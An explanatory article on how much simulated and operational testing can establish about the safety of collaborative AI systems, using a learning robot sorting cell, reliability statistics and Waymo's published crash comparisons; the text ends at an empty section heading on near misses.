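# Simulation as safety evidence for collaborative AI systems, and the limits of measuring them in production

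## Collaborative AI systems and the two places to test them

A collaborative AI system is a machine with learned components that shares a physical space with people and works with them towards a common goal. A typical example is a factory robot arm that handles parts next to a worker, with no fence between them. Because the worker is within the arm's reach, a software error can injure them, so the developers need evidence that the system is acceptably safe before anyone works beside it.

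They can look for those grounds in two places. One is production, the real setting where the finished system works and they can record what it does and what harm follows. The other is a simulator, a program that computes how the machine, objects and people would move and what the sensors would register. Developers are generally said to rely on the simulator, which raises the question of how much a simulated result can establish about injuries in a real workplace. The same question arises for automated vehicles, where researchers have done most of the measuring, and more recently for software agents built on language models.

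### The robot cell

*Collaborative AI Needs Stronger Assurances Driven by Risks* (Adigun, Camilli and colleagues, 2021) defines collaborative AI systems as systems that share a physical space and a goal with people and depend on machine learning, either to imitate human perception or to learn a task by watching someone do it. This excludes a fenced-off welding robot, because nobody works next to it, and a robot that repeats a fixed program beside a worker, because none of its behaviour is learned.

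Their example is a demonstration cell at the ARENA laboratory of Fraunhofer Italia, a research institute in Bolzano. A conveyor belt carries objects of various shapes and colours past a robotic arm and a human operator, who sort them together. A camera feeds images to a neural network, which classifies each object so that the arm can put it in the right box. The operator teaches the system the sorting rule by demonstration while it runs, and can correct mistakes through gestures, as Camilli, Felderer and colleagues (2021) explain in *Towards Risk Modeling for Collaborative AI*, an earlier paper on the same example.

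Papers on closely related demonstrators describe the teaching in more detail. CORAL, the robot in *CAIS-DMA* (2023), gets its training labels by tracking the operator's skeleton to learn which box an object belongs in. In *Modeling Resilience of Collaborative AI Systems* (2024), the network assigns a probability to every object class and takes the highest as its confidence. If that confidence is below a set threshold, the system leaves the sorting to the human; otherwise the arm acts alone. After a misclassification, the operator can switch the robot back to learning. The aim, according to *Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023), is to sort with as little human intervention as possible. The division of labour therefore shifts as the network improves, so the system an engineer tests in the first week may behave differently in the tenth.

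The cell protects the operator by speed and separation monitoring, one of the collaboration modes in the ISO safety standards for robots. The controller keeps a safety zone around the arm, which grows as the arm moves faster, and continuously checks that the operator stays outside it. A learned component can undermine this in two ways. If online teaching has left the classifier inaccurate, the arm may swing towards a box the operator did not expect. And if a neural network also locates the operator's hands for the braking controller, the arm does not brake for a hand the network fails to detect.

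### Why simulators, and what a safety case needs from them

Adigun and colleagues write that developers could collect evidence by measuring collaborative AI systems directly in production, but that the measurements usually rely on simulators because these systems are safety-critical. They cite no survey and give no count to support this. Their own use of the robot simulator CoppeliaSim is one instance of the practice.

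The evidence supports the reason given for using simulation better than it supports the word "usually". The University of York's *Using simulation*, practical guidance on collaborative robots, recommends simulation because engineers can explore safety without endangering the operator or the machine. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, notes that road tests expose other road users to the failures that testers hope to find. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies working on automated driving. Two stressed moving suitable tests into simulation because physical testing is expensive, slow and potentially hazardous, though they would still test physically wherever hardware, delays or sensor effects matter. The sample is small, consists mostly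 of the researchers' own contacts and comes from a different industry, so it makes the claim about robot cells only plausible.

All evidence has to fit into a safety case (Adigun and colleagues call it an "assurance case"), a structured argument that links claims about safety to the observations behind them. For the cell, the top claim might be that the arm never touches the operator. That claim depends on a narrower one, that the risk of the event "insufficient distance" is acceptable during close interaction. Camilli and colleagues define that event measurably as the distance between person and robot falling below the limit set by the current safety zone. They also list the conditions under which to check for it, including the light level, human movement at up to 2 metres per second and robot movement at 0.5 to 2 metres per second.

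An observation supports such an argument only if it concerns the situation in the claim, measures the quantity in the claim and covers the stated range of conditions. If the observation is simulated, there must also be a reason to believe that the real cell would have behaved the same way. Uneventful runs are weak evidence on their own. According to the York guidance, an absence of observed hazards does not demonstrate safety. For example, a thousand uneventful runs prove little if the simulated operator never reached towards the moving arm.

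How good the simulator must be depends on what the engineers want from it. They may want to find a hazard, to compare two designs, or to estimate how often harm will occur. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, supply a notation that makes the difference precise. Let $x$ be a sequence of disturbances, meaning everything in the surroundings that the test varies over time, such as a reaching hand or a dimming lamp. Let $f(x)$ be the course of events that results, and let $\psi$ be the safety property, here that the arm keeps its distance. To find a hazard is to find any single $x$ for which $f(x)$ violates $\psi$. To estimate the frequency of failure is to compute

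$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}\{f(x) \notin \psi\}\right],$$

where the term in brackets is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and the average runs over disturbances weighted by how likely each one is in the real environment.

Finding a hazard doesn't require a very accurate simulator, because engineers can restage the suspicious case on the real machine, with a dummy in the operator's place, and see whether it happens. An estimate of $P_{\text{fail}}$ can't be checked so quickly. The simulator must get $f$ right across the whole region where failures occur, and someone must know how often real operators reach across the belt. Comparing two designs requires more accuracy than finding a hazard but less than estimating $P_{\text{fail}}$. The better design only has to come out better in simulation, so an error that inflates both failure rates equally doesn't change the result.

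Experiments on real robot arms partly support this. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three learned control programs, or policies, in four matched settings, running each combination thirty times in simulation and thirty times on a physical arm. The same unsafe behaviour appeared in both places. For example, one policy knocked an object over before opening a drawer. The policies' ranking by the share of runs that finished the task safely also matched in all four settings. But the simulated and physical rates of safety violations were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.09 across the twelve combinations, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly and 0 that there was no such relationship.

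The "finished safely" measure mixes competence with safety. When Peng and colleagues compared policies on violations alone, the simulator's ordering matched the physical one in only two of six cases, so the encouraging result about comparison may reflect task success more than safety. The physical scenes also matched the simulated ones only approximately, a human scored the physical runs while software scored the simulated ones, and none of the tasks involved working with a person. Simulation was also better at ranking policies than at estimating their success rates in *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), which concerns task success and not safety. It picked the better of two policies in eight of nine comparisons, but its success rates were off by about 31 percentage points on average.

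### From all-software simulation to production

Simulation and production are the two ends of a sequence of test stages. Lambertenghi and colleagues define the early stages for road vehicles, and the practitioners whom Song and colleagues interviewed describe moving from those stages to the proving ground and the public road. The table applies the same sequence to the robot cell.

| Setting | What is real | What it could look like in the robot cell |
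|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | Nothing; even the control logic is a model | A mathematical sketch of the controller steers a modelled arm |
| Software-in-the-loop | The system's own software | The actual neural network receives computer-generated images |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Software and some physical hardware | The arm's control computer receives simulated camera signals |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop, or mixed reality | The whole machine | The real arm moves in an empty cell and reacts to a virtual operator |
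| Physical trial | Everything, under controlled conditions | The arm sorts real objects beside a dummy or a trained tester |
| Production | Everything, in ordinary work | Employees use the cell on a normal shift |

Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that a label such as "hardware-in-the-loop" does not specify which parts of a test are real, and they classify six parts separately: the scenario, the other actors, perception, localization (how the vehicle knows where it is), actuation, and the control computer with its software. A test in which a real camera records real hands while the robot arm is simulated would not fit neatly under any of these labels, though it might be a sensible way to test the camera.

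Song and colleagues report that test settings, from software simulation to production, yield different kinds of evidence, and that practitioners return to earlier ones when the software changes. Software simulation can cover huge numbers of situations, including rare and dangerous ones, but it cannot reveal a failing cable or a late brake signal. Production adds ordinary workers and, in this cell, a classifier that keeps learning from them.

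A cheaper kind of test leaves out the interaction. Engineers play recorded images to the neural network and count its mistakes. In a closed-loop test, by contrast, the system's actions change what it perceives next. Suppose the network misses the operator's hand in one image. In a recording, the miss doesn't affect the next image, so the hand is visible again and the test logs one error among thousands. In a closed loop, the arm keeps moving after the miss and may block the camera's view of the hand, making the next image harder to interpret.

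*Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports a case study of an automated car in which tests on fixed data missed many safety violations that closed-loop tests exposed, because small errors could not accumulate. Whenever the fixed data did produce a large error, the closed-loop test produced a severe violation. Passing the fixed-data tests was therefore only weak evidence of safety. A follow-up, *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), reports results in line with an earlier finding that accuracy on fixed data correlates only weakly with closed-loop performance. Adigun and colleagues cite the 2019 study in arguing for closed-loop tests of collaborative systems. The networks in that study are old and drove cars, but the way errors accumulate does not depend on the networks' age or on the task being driving.

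### How a simulated result can mislead

Every rung below the physical trial replaces something real with a model, and the difference between a simulated result and its real counterpart is called the reality gap. One term that helps describe this gap is fidelity, which is how accurately a simulator reproduces chosen properties of the real thing. If objects on the simulated belt reach the arm at the same moment as objects on the real belt, the simulator has high fidelity in timing, even if the network can't recognize a computer-drawn glove as a glove.

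Validity is a property of a conclusion. Suppose that in simulation the arm stops in time whenever the light exceeds 100 lux, and an engineer concludes that the factory needs lighting at least that bright. Adigun and colleagues derive a rule of this type from their simulated runs. The engineer's conclusion is valid only if the network responds to dim real light as it does to dim rendered light.

A simulator can err in either direction. It creates false confidence when it misses a failure that occurs in reality. According to the York guidance, this can happen because many simulators advance in fixed time steps, and a long step can skip a brief collision. In the cell, an arm travelling at 2 metres per second covers 20 centimetres in a tenth of a second. If the simulator checks for contact only that often, the arm can strike the operator's fingers and be clear of them before the next check, so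 the run counts as safe.

A false alarm is a simulated failure that does not occur in reality. If a clear plastic guard stands between the operator and part of the arm's path, a monitor that measures only straight-line distance will report danger whenever the operator leans towards the guard. The York guidance, which describes the same effect with a barrier around a welder, favours monitors that err towards false alarms. That seems right where someone could be injured, though engineers then spend time repairing faults that exist only in the simulator.

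One way to filter out false alarms is to repeat the test in other simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) counts a failure as a genuine defect only if it appears in all three of the simulators used, and treats the rest as invalid. But the three simulators can share a mistake, and only one of them may be detailed enough to show a real failure. Discarding its result as a false alarm would then give testers false confidence in the system.

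A simulator's validity depends on the conclusion drawn from it, so the same simulator can be fit for one test and unfit for another. The practitioners in Song and colleagues' study said that a simulation good enough for testing planning or control may be unsuitable for perception, because lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour are costly or difficult to reproduce. Planning the arm's motion depends on geometry, speeds and braking distances, which engineers can measure on the real arm and copy into the simulator, whereas the camera's network depends on glare, skin, fabric and sensor noise.

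Even a good score on synthetic images may not show that a network will work on real ones. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) describes networks that mark out the right region of a synthetic image while relying on scene content that does not reliably carry over to real images. In the cell, a network might find simulated hands by their uniform colour and score perfectly, then fail to detect the hands of a worker wearing patterned gloves.

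Adding general realism does not solve this. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026) describes accrediting a simulator as showing that its fidelity is sufficient for a declared use. Few studies gather the measurements needed to connect fidelity to use. Only 61 of the 235 that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed report measures from more than one of four families: sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. For the robot cell, the declared use could be as narrow as one question about one run. If engineers give the controller the exact position of the simulated hand and the arm stops short of it, they learn something about braking but nothing about whether the camera would have found the hand.

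## How much operation a safety claim requires

Engineers who distrust their simulator could in principle run the real cell instead, count the dangerous failures and divide by the hours of running. A short calculation shows how many hours they would need.

### Three million hours

Suppose that dangerous failures happen independently of one another, at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The probability of seeing none in $n$ hours is then $e^{-\lambda n}$. If the cell does run for $n$ hours without a failure, high values of $\lambda$ become hard to believe, because they would have made such a run unlikely. The usual convention rules out every value that gives the uneventful run less than a 5% chance. The largest value left standing is the 95% upper limit:

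$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda_{\max} = \frac{-\ln(0.05)}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If the target is assumed to be at most one dangerous failure per million hours, setting $3/n$ equal to one in a million gives $n$ = 3 million failure-free hours. A single cell running 4,000 hours a year would need 750 years to accumulate that many hours, while a thousand identical cells would need nine months.

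A cell must be much safer than the target to be likely to pass this test. A cell with half the permitted failure rate would produce an average of 1.5 failures in 3 million hours, and has only a 22% chance of producing none. Even a cell ten times safer than the target fails about one time in four.

If one failure occurs, the developers need a longer test. The calculation must now include the probability of zero or one failure, so with $m = \lambda n$ the equation becomes $e^{-m}(1+m) = 0.05$, which gives $m \approx 4.74$. That requires 4.74 million hours, or about 14 months with the thousand cells. A second failure raises the requirement to 6.3 million hours. These numbers hold only if the developers fix the length of the test beforehand. If they plan for 3 million hours and extend to 4.74 million when a failure occurs, a cell with a failure rate exactly at the permitted limit gets two chances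 to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

### The same arithmetic on the road

The best-known version of this calculation is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles automated vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Their benchmark was the 2013 record of human drivers in the United States: 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. To convert miles into years, they assumed 100 cars driving day and night, all year, at an average of 25 miles per hour.

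| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than the human one, with no event during the test | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate known to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
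| Rate 20% better than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The top row is the $3/n$ bound again. The second row is much larger because precision depends on the number of events observed. To know a rate to within 20%, the testers must see about $(1.96/0.2)^2 \approx 96$ deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The mileage in the third row depends on how much better the cars are than human drivers. For an improvement of 5% instead of 20%, Kalra and Paddock calculate 215 billion miles. They also treat the human rate as fixed and known, which makes the test look easier than it is, since the death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

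By 2020, cars operated by Waymo, a developer of driverless vehicles, had driven more than 20 million miles in autonomous mode, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020). That distance exceeds the 3.9 million and 1.6 million miles in the top row, but the row also requires an unchanged vehicle and no injury or crash. The assumption of 100 cars was already generous in 2016, and the years required fall in proportion as fleets grow. A thousand cars on the same schedule would cover 275 million miles in 15 months but would still need 40 years to cover 8.8 billion.

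Counting events more frequent than death would require less operation, as the table shows. Crashes and injuries are suitable measures if the safety claim is about them. Developers of automated cars have also published counts of disengagements, the occasions when a human driver takes over. These are far more common than serious accidents, but Zhao and colleagues advise against using them to measure safety. A nervous test driver may take over when nothing is wrong, and a dangerous moment goes unrecorded if neither the car nor the driver notices it and no collision follows. The driver may also pay less attention as the car improves, so the count can fall because the driver misses more of the dangerous moments. Protective stops in a robot cell have the same defect. If the network fails to detect hands, the arm brakes less often, and the log records fewer stops although the cell is more dangerous.

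### Why more debugging and more backups do not close the gap

Software engineers reached this conclusion about aircraft before anyone applied it to cars. The requirement being discussed at the time was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for ten billion hours on average before failing. If 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear, and a single failure is poor statistical evidence.

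Butler and Finelli then examined two ways to reduce the testing required. In the first, programmers fix each fault as it appears, record how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate the curve. Using data from an earlier experiment, they fitted such a curve to a program whose chance of failing on a given input had dropped from 98% to less than 0.1% over six stages of repair. Even if the curve held all the way down to the aircraft requirement, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of running at ten inputs a second.

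Frequent faults appear earlier in operation than rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give an example from the testing of a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the estimated average time to the next failure grew by a factor of less than four, while the total running time grew by a factor of almost twelve. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution.

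The other way is redundancy. Three teams write three versions of a program, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million executions, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for everyone. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli discuss, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Testers can't establish independence with less testing either, because they would have to measure the rate of joint failures, which are as rare as the system failures they wanted to avoid measuring. The same problem applies to a robot cell that uses two neural networks to detect the operator's hands. If both were trained on similar images, both can miss a hand in an unfamiliar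 glove.

Butler and Finelli argue that no practical amount of testing can establish the failure rate of real-time software that must fail less than once per ten million hours. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a short retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue that the limit depends on the system and on what evidence engineers can collect about it. They complain that others had wrongly credited them with a single limit for all systems, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, agrees that quantification is unlikely to be practical in every case but argues that it is possible in at least one meaningful case, and that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, leaves the matter unresolved.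 *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the standard recommends probabilistic testing of software but also recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way.

### What prior evidence adds

The $3/n$ bound leaves out what the engineers knew before the test. They may have verified the braking controller line by line, or built ten similar cells that never hurt anyone. In a Bayesian analysis, the assessor expresses this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates. Bayes' theorem then combines the prior with the test results to give an updated distribution, the posterior.

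With almost no prior knowledge, an assessor can conclude little from failure-free operation. Littlewood and Strigini show that, under one way of representing ignorance, a system that has run for $t_0$ hours without failure has a 50% chance of running for another $t_0$ hours without failure. They then ask what an assessor must have believed beforehand to conclude, after only 1,000 failure-free hours, that the system has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In their example, the assessor must have given it a 45.8% chance before the test, so the test raises the probability by only about four percentage points.

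A full prior distribution is also difficult to justify, since nobody knows the probability of every possible failure rate. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask the assessor for much less. The assessor states a confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious engineering goal $\epsilon$, and a floor below which no real machine could go. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever one gives the least favourable answer. To claim with confidence $c$ that the rate is no higher than $p$, after a test without failures, their result reduces for small rates to approximately

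$$n = \frac{1}{p-\epsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right).$$

For cars, the goal was a death rate one hundredth that of human drivers, and the claim was a rate no higher than theirs. To support the claim, an assessor who was 90% confident beforehand that the cars met the goal needed 69 million miles without a death, and one who was 10% confident needed 476 million. The RAND calculation required 275 million.

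The same formula applies to the cell. Suppose the goal is one dangerous failure per 100 million hours and the claim is still one per million. If the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the cell meets the goal, the required operation falls from 3 million hours to about 755,000, or ten weeks for the thousand cells. With 10% prior confidence, it rises to 5.2 million hours. With 95%, it is zero, because the assessor already has the confidence that the test was meant to establish.

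So an overconfident prior can greatly inflate the final confidence. Suppose the assessor claimed 90% confidence when the evidence justified only 10%. After 755,000 hours without failure, the formula gives 95% confidence in the claim, but the justified figure is 19%. The shorter test is also easier to pass by luck. A cell that fails on average once per million hours has a 47% chance of running 755,000 hours without failure, compared with 5% for 3 million hours.

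After a failure during the test, an assessor who started out confident can need more miles than one who didn't. Zhao and colleagues calculate the miles needed to support a claim of about four deaths per billion miles after one death has occurred. An assessor who starts with a flat prior, treating all rates as equally likely, needs 1.15 billion miles, and one who starts with 90% confidence in the goal needs 3.88 billion. This counterintuitive result follows from taking the least favourable prior. If the cars that meet the goal might be almost perfect, a death is strong evidence that this car isn't one of them.

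All of this depends on where the prior confidence comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulation, verification of simple safety subsystems that contain no learned parts, and the history of similar products. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly holds that fairly high prior confidence could reduce the testing of an automated vehicle to a feasible amount. A good track record supports only limited confidence. If a development method has succeeded in all ten of its past projects, and nothing else is known about it, the formula that Littlewood and Strigini use gives an expected chance of success in the eleventh of 11/12, or about 92%. That figure assumes the eleventh project resembles the others, but Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of similarity between software projects.

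### The assumptions behind the bound

Every figure so far is based on identical machines facing the same hazard every hour. Real cells differ from this in several ways, most of which disadvantage anyone who relies on the figures.

A constant rate is the easiest assumption to relax. If the rate varies, a failure-free test still puts an upper bound on its average over the hours tested, but the rate in some conditions can be much higher than that average. Suppose trainees operate the cell 5% of the time. An average of one failure per million hours is compatible with one per 50,000 hours when a trainee is at the belt, if there are no failures at other times. If the test used only experienced staff, the bound does not cover trainees.

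Hours of exposure may also not be independent. If a worker wears the same gloves for a week, the camera gets something closer to one trial of those gloves than to eighty. Failures can cluster too, because the situation that caused one often persists into the next hour. Zhao and colleagues assume independence from mile to mile and acknowledge that this is an approximation. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the same conservative method to tests that may influence one another. In its analysis of automated vehicles, consecutive failures raise the required mileage more than the same number of failures spread out.

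Pooling a thousand cells assumes that the cells are interchangeable. If ten of them stand under skylights and fail a hundred times as often as the target allows, while the other 990 never fail, the fleet average is exactly on target, but the people working under the skylights face a hundred times the permitted risk. Pooling also shortens the time each cell runs. In nine months each cell runs for only 3,000 hours, so the test can't reveal a cable that frays after 10,000.

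The last assumption is that the software and its surroundings stay the same. A robot cell that learns from its operator violates this assumption by design. Even when software never changes, its surroundings affect its reliability. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to measure the difference between sites well enough to correct for it.

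### When an update cancels the evidence

Developers release new software far more often than every nine months. If the thousand cells received an update every month, each version would accumulate about 333,000 hours, and a record with no failures would support an upper limit no lower than nine failures per million hours, nine times the target. To support a lower limit, developers must carry evidence over from one version to the next.

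An update isn't necessarily an improvement. A repair may introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make things. They add that some large systems, after a long history of repairs, reach a stage at which the next fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to increase it. A long downward trend in failures also provides little evidence that a new version is safe. Zhao and colleagues observe that a forecast based on the trend doesn't account for a harmful update until the next failure occurs, but safety depends on the version just released.

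They also calculate how much of the evidence carries over to a new version. In their example, version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, which, with the strong prior, is just enough to claim at 95% confidence that its death rate is no worse than the human one. When the developers release version B, it needs no further miles if they are certain that it is no worse than A, about 19 million if they are 99% confident, and about 170 million if they are 80% confident. The last figure is more than the 69 million A needed.

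The last result is higher than the 69 million miles that seem to be enough if the assessor discards A's record, because the 69 million figure assumes 90% prior confidence that the car meets the ambitious goal. The assessor had that confidence in A but believes only that B is probably no worse than A, and the method assumes the least favourable case consistent with that belief. If the developers can justify 90% confidence in B directly, for instance because they have verified its safety subsystem again, they can use the lower figure.

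An update cancels the earlier evidence when nothing limits what it can change. The clearest case is retraining the network that finds the operator's hands, since the new network may fail on images that the old one handled well. Evidence carries over better when the change is confined. For example, a laser scanner and a simple controller with no learned parts might stop the arm whenever someone comes too close, using separate hardware that the update doesn't touch. After the developers retrain the sorting network, the hours that the scanner and controller have accumulated still count, but not in full. As Zhao and colleagues note, a change to the learned part alters the set of failures that the safety subsystem has to catch. If the new network makes the arm swing faster towards the operator, the scanner and controller have to make harder stops than the ones in their record.

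### From real hours to simulated ones

The arithmetic shows only that developers cannot demonstrate, by operating a system before its release, that a rare harm is as rare as it should be. They can demonstrate that more frequent events stay within a required limit. Zhao and colleagues give the example of vehicles for restricted industrial or agricultural sites, where the requirement may be only one failure per thousand miles. Fewer than a thousand failure-free miles are enough if developers start with strong prior confidence, and two or three times as many are needed if they don't.

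Kalra and Paddock list simulation among several methods that could supplement road testing, and warn that even with all of them it may be impossible to establish a vehicle's safety before release. They do not claim that simulation must supply the evidence that real operation can't, and a shortage of evidence from real operation does not make evidence from simulation any better.

Simulation does remove the shortage of hours. Computers can run 3 million simulated hours without a factory, and Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 2011 that cheaper computing had eased the limit on the length of tests. The remaining doubt, they wrote, then shifts to the test equipment and to the program that decides whether each run was a failure. A small extension of the bound shows how serious this is. Suppose the simulator reproduces a share $s$ of the real dangerous failures, at their true frequency, and misses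 the rest. Then $n$ failure-free simulated hours limit the real rate to about

$$\lambda_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{s\,n}.$$

3 million hours support the target of one failure per million hours if the simulator can show every kind of failure, but only one per 100,000 if it can show a tenth of them. More computing lowers the limit only if the engineers know $s$ or a lower bound on it, which they can't learn from the simulator alone.

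## Records of deployed systems

Failures that a simulator cannot show happen in real operation, so a long enough production record should reveal them. Waymo has the largest such public record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas, with far fewer injury crashes than the company estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance.

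Waymo publishes this comparison itself and updates it as it files crash reports with the government. The counts below are calculated from the reductions it reports. For example, Waymo reports "55 fewer" serious crashes, a 94.82% reduction, which implies that human drivers would have had about 58 and Waymo's cars had 3.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
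| Crash with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Crash that deployed an airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Crash with any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Waymo had 0.01 serious crashes per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. Waymo's rate rests on only three crashes, and luck could easily have changed that count. The usual 95% interval around a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, but even 8.8 crashes would put Waymo 85% below the human rate, so luck can't explain the difference.

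Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Its 271.3 million miles almost equal the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated a test with no deaths would require. At the national death rate they used, human drivers would cause only about three deaths over that distance.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, requires from operators of automated vehicles. For human drivers, it uses police crash records and state mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where its cars operate. The human figures exclude freeways.

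The fair unit for comparing an automated fleet with human drivers is crashed vehicles per mile. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles of traffic, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A fleet operator counts only its own car in such a collision, so its rate is comparable to the second figure. Nationally, human drivers had 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the first number as the benchmark would make an automated fleet look almost 1.8 times worse than it should.

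Human drivers also fail to report many crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo divides the reported human injury rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%, from about 2.56 to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. This changes the comparison less than the size of the correction suggests, because Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 82% lower than the human rate with the correction and would still be 74% lower without it. Waymo doesn't correct the other two outcomes, which probably makes those comparisons slightly unfavourable to its cars.

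Location has a larger effect. The human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Against the Phoenix benchmark, the reduction for Waymo's San Francisco cars would shrink from 90% to 66%. Streets within one city differ too, so Waymo divides the map into small areas and computes a weighted average,

$$B = \sum_i w_i r_i,$$

where $r_i$ is the human crash rate in area $i$ and $w_i$ is the share of Waymo's own miles driven there. Suppose human drivers have two crashes per million miles downtown and one in the suburbs, and divide their driving equally between them. Their average is 1.5. If Waymo does 80% of its driving downtown, its benchmark is 1.8.

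### Where the comparison is open to dispute

Waymo chose the method and supplies the mileage, and its researchers wrote the papers behind the method. But the method has passed peer review, and anyone can download the list of crashes and match it to the federal reports. Journalists have also used the federal data. An analysis described in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* found that the company's crash rate per million miles was falling, although accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it put more of them on the road.

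The choice of comparison group is harder to settle. The benchmark includes drunk drivers, exhausted drivers and people in old cars with few safety features. It is therefore suitable for estimating how injuries change when Waymo's cars replace average traffic, but not for deciding whether the software drives as well as a sober, attentive professional. Waymo says it cannot compute a benchmark for sober drivers or taxi drivers because nobody has adequate public figures for how far they drive. In a study with Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the general population of vehicles and 90% fewer than recent models, so newer vehicles seem to explain little of the difference.

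The benchmark also isn't adjusted for time of day. Human crash rates are higher late at night, but the state mileage figures are annual averages. The benchmark therefore understates the human crash rate for comparable driving if Waymo's cars do an unusually large share of their driving at night, and overstates it if that share is unusually small.

Waymo's crash totals depend on its rules for counting. It includes a crash only if something touched its car, to match police data, which lists only vehicles involved in the contact. A driver who swerves around a stopped robotaxi and hits a tree would not add to Waymo's total. A crash counts as serious only if a police report confirms the injury, and if Waymo can't obtain the report in time, it marks the case as unknown. Because there are only three confirmed cases, two more would lower the reduction in serious crashes from 95% to 91%.

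Empty cars are unlikely to explain much of the 82% fall in Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo's cars sometimes travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure, but airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the seat, and airbag crashes also fell by 82%.

None of these objections seems large enough to reverse the result for surface streets, but they do leave the exact percentage uncertain. A separate limitation is that the total combines many versions of the software. Waymo uses the crash record to check its safety process after the fact, but says it decides whether a particular release is safe enough based on a safety case completed before the release.

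### Robots have injury records without hours

Calculating a similar rate for robots would require data on both injuries and exposure, but injury registers record only the injuries. In the United States, employers must report every work-related death, hospital admission, amputation and loss of an eye to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the workplace regulator. They record less severe injuries in their own logs. A robot that runs for ten years without hurting anyone generates no entry, so the register cannot show how many hours robots operate safely for each injury.

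Dividing injuries by the number of installed robots ignores how long people spend near each one. Suppose two factories each have 100 robots and one injury a year. In the first, each robot stands behind a fence, and technicians spend a total of ten hours a year inside it. In the second, an operator works beside each robot for 4,000 hours a year. The injury rate per robot is the same, but the first factory has one injury per 1,000 hours of exposure and the second has one per 400,000. Pooling their data would understate the hourly risk to the technicians and overstate it for the operators.

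The cause of an injury may be just as hard to determine. When a short report records only that a robot arm struck a worker's hand, the cause could be a neural network that failed to detect the hand, or a technician who reached into a conventional machine without switching it off. Only the first case would give engineers any information about learned components.

The hours are not difficult to measure, since a controller can log how long the arm has moved and a safety scanner can log how much of that time someone was nearby. But Waymo owns its entire fleet and can add up the miles, whereas a robot manufacturer usually sells the arm, and the logs stay with the factory. Someone would have to collect logs from many employers, using consistent definitions, to calculate a rate for collaborative robots comparable to Waymo's.

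### Near misses and protective stops

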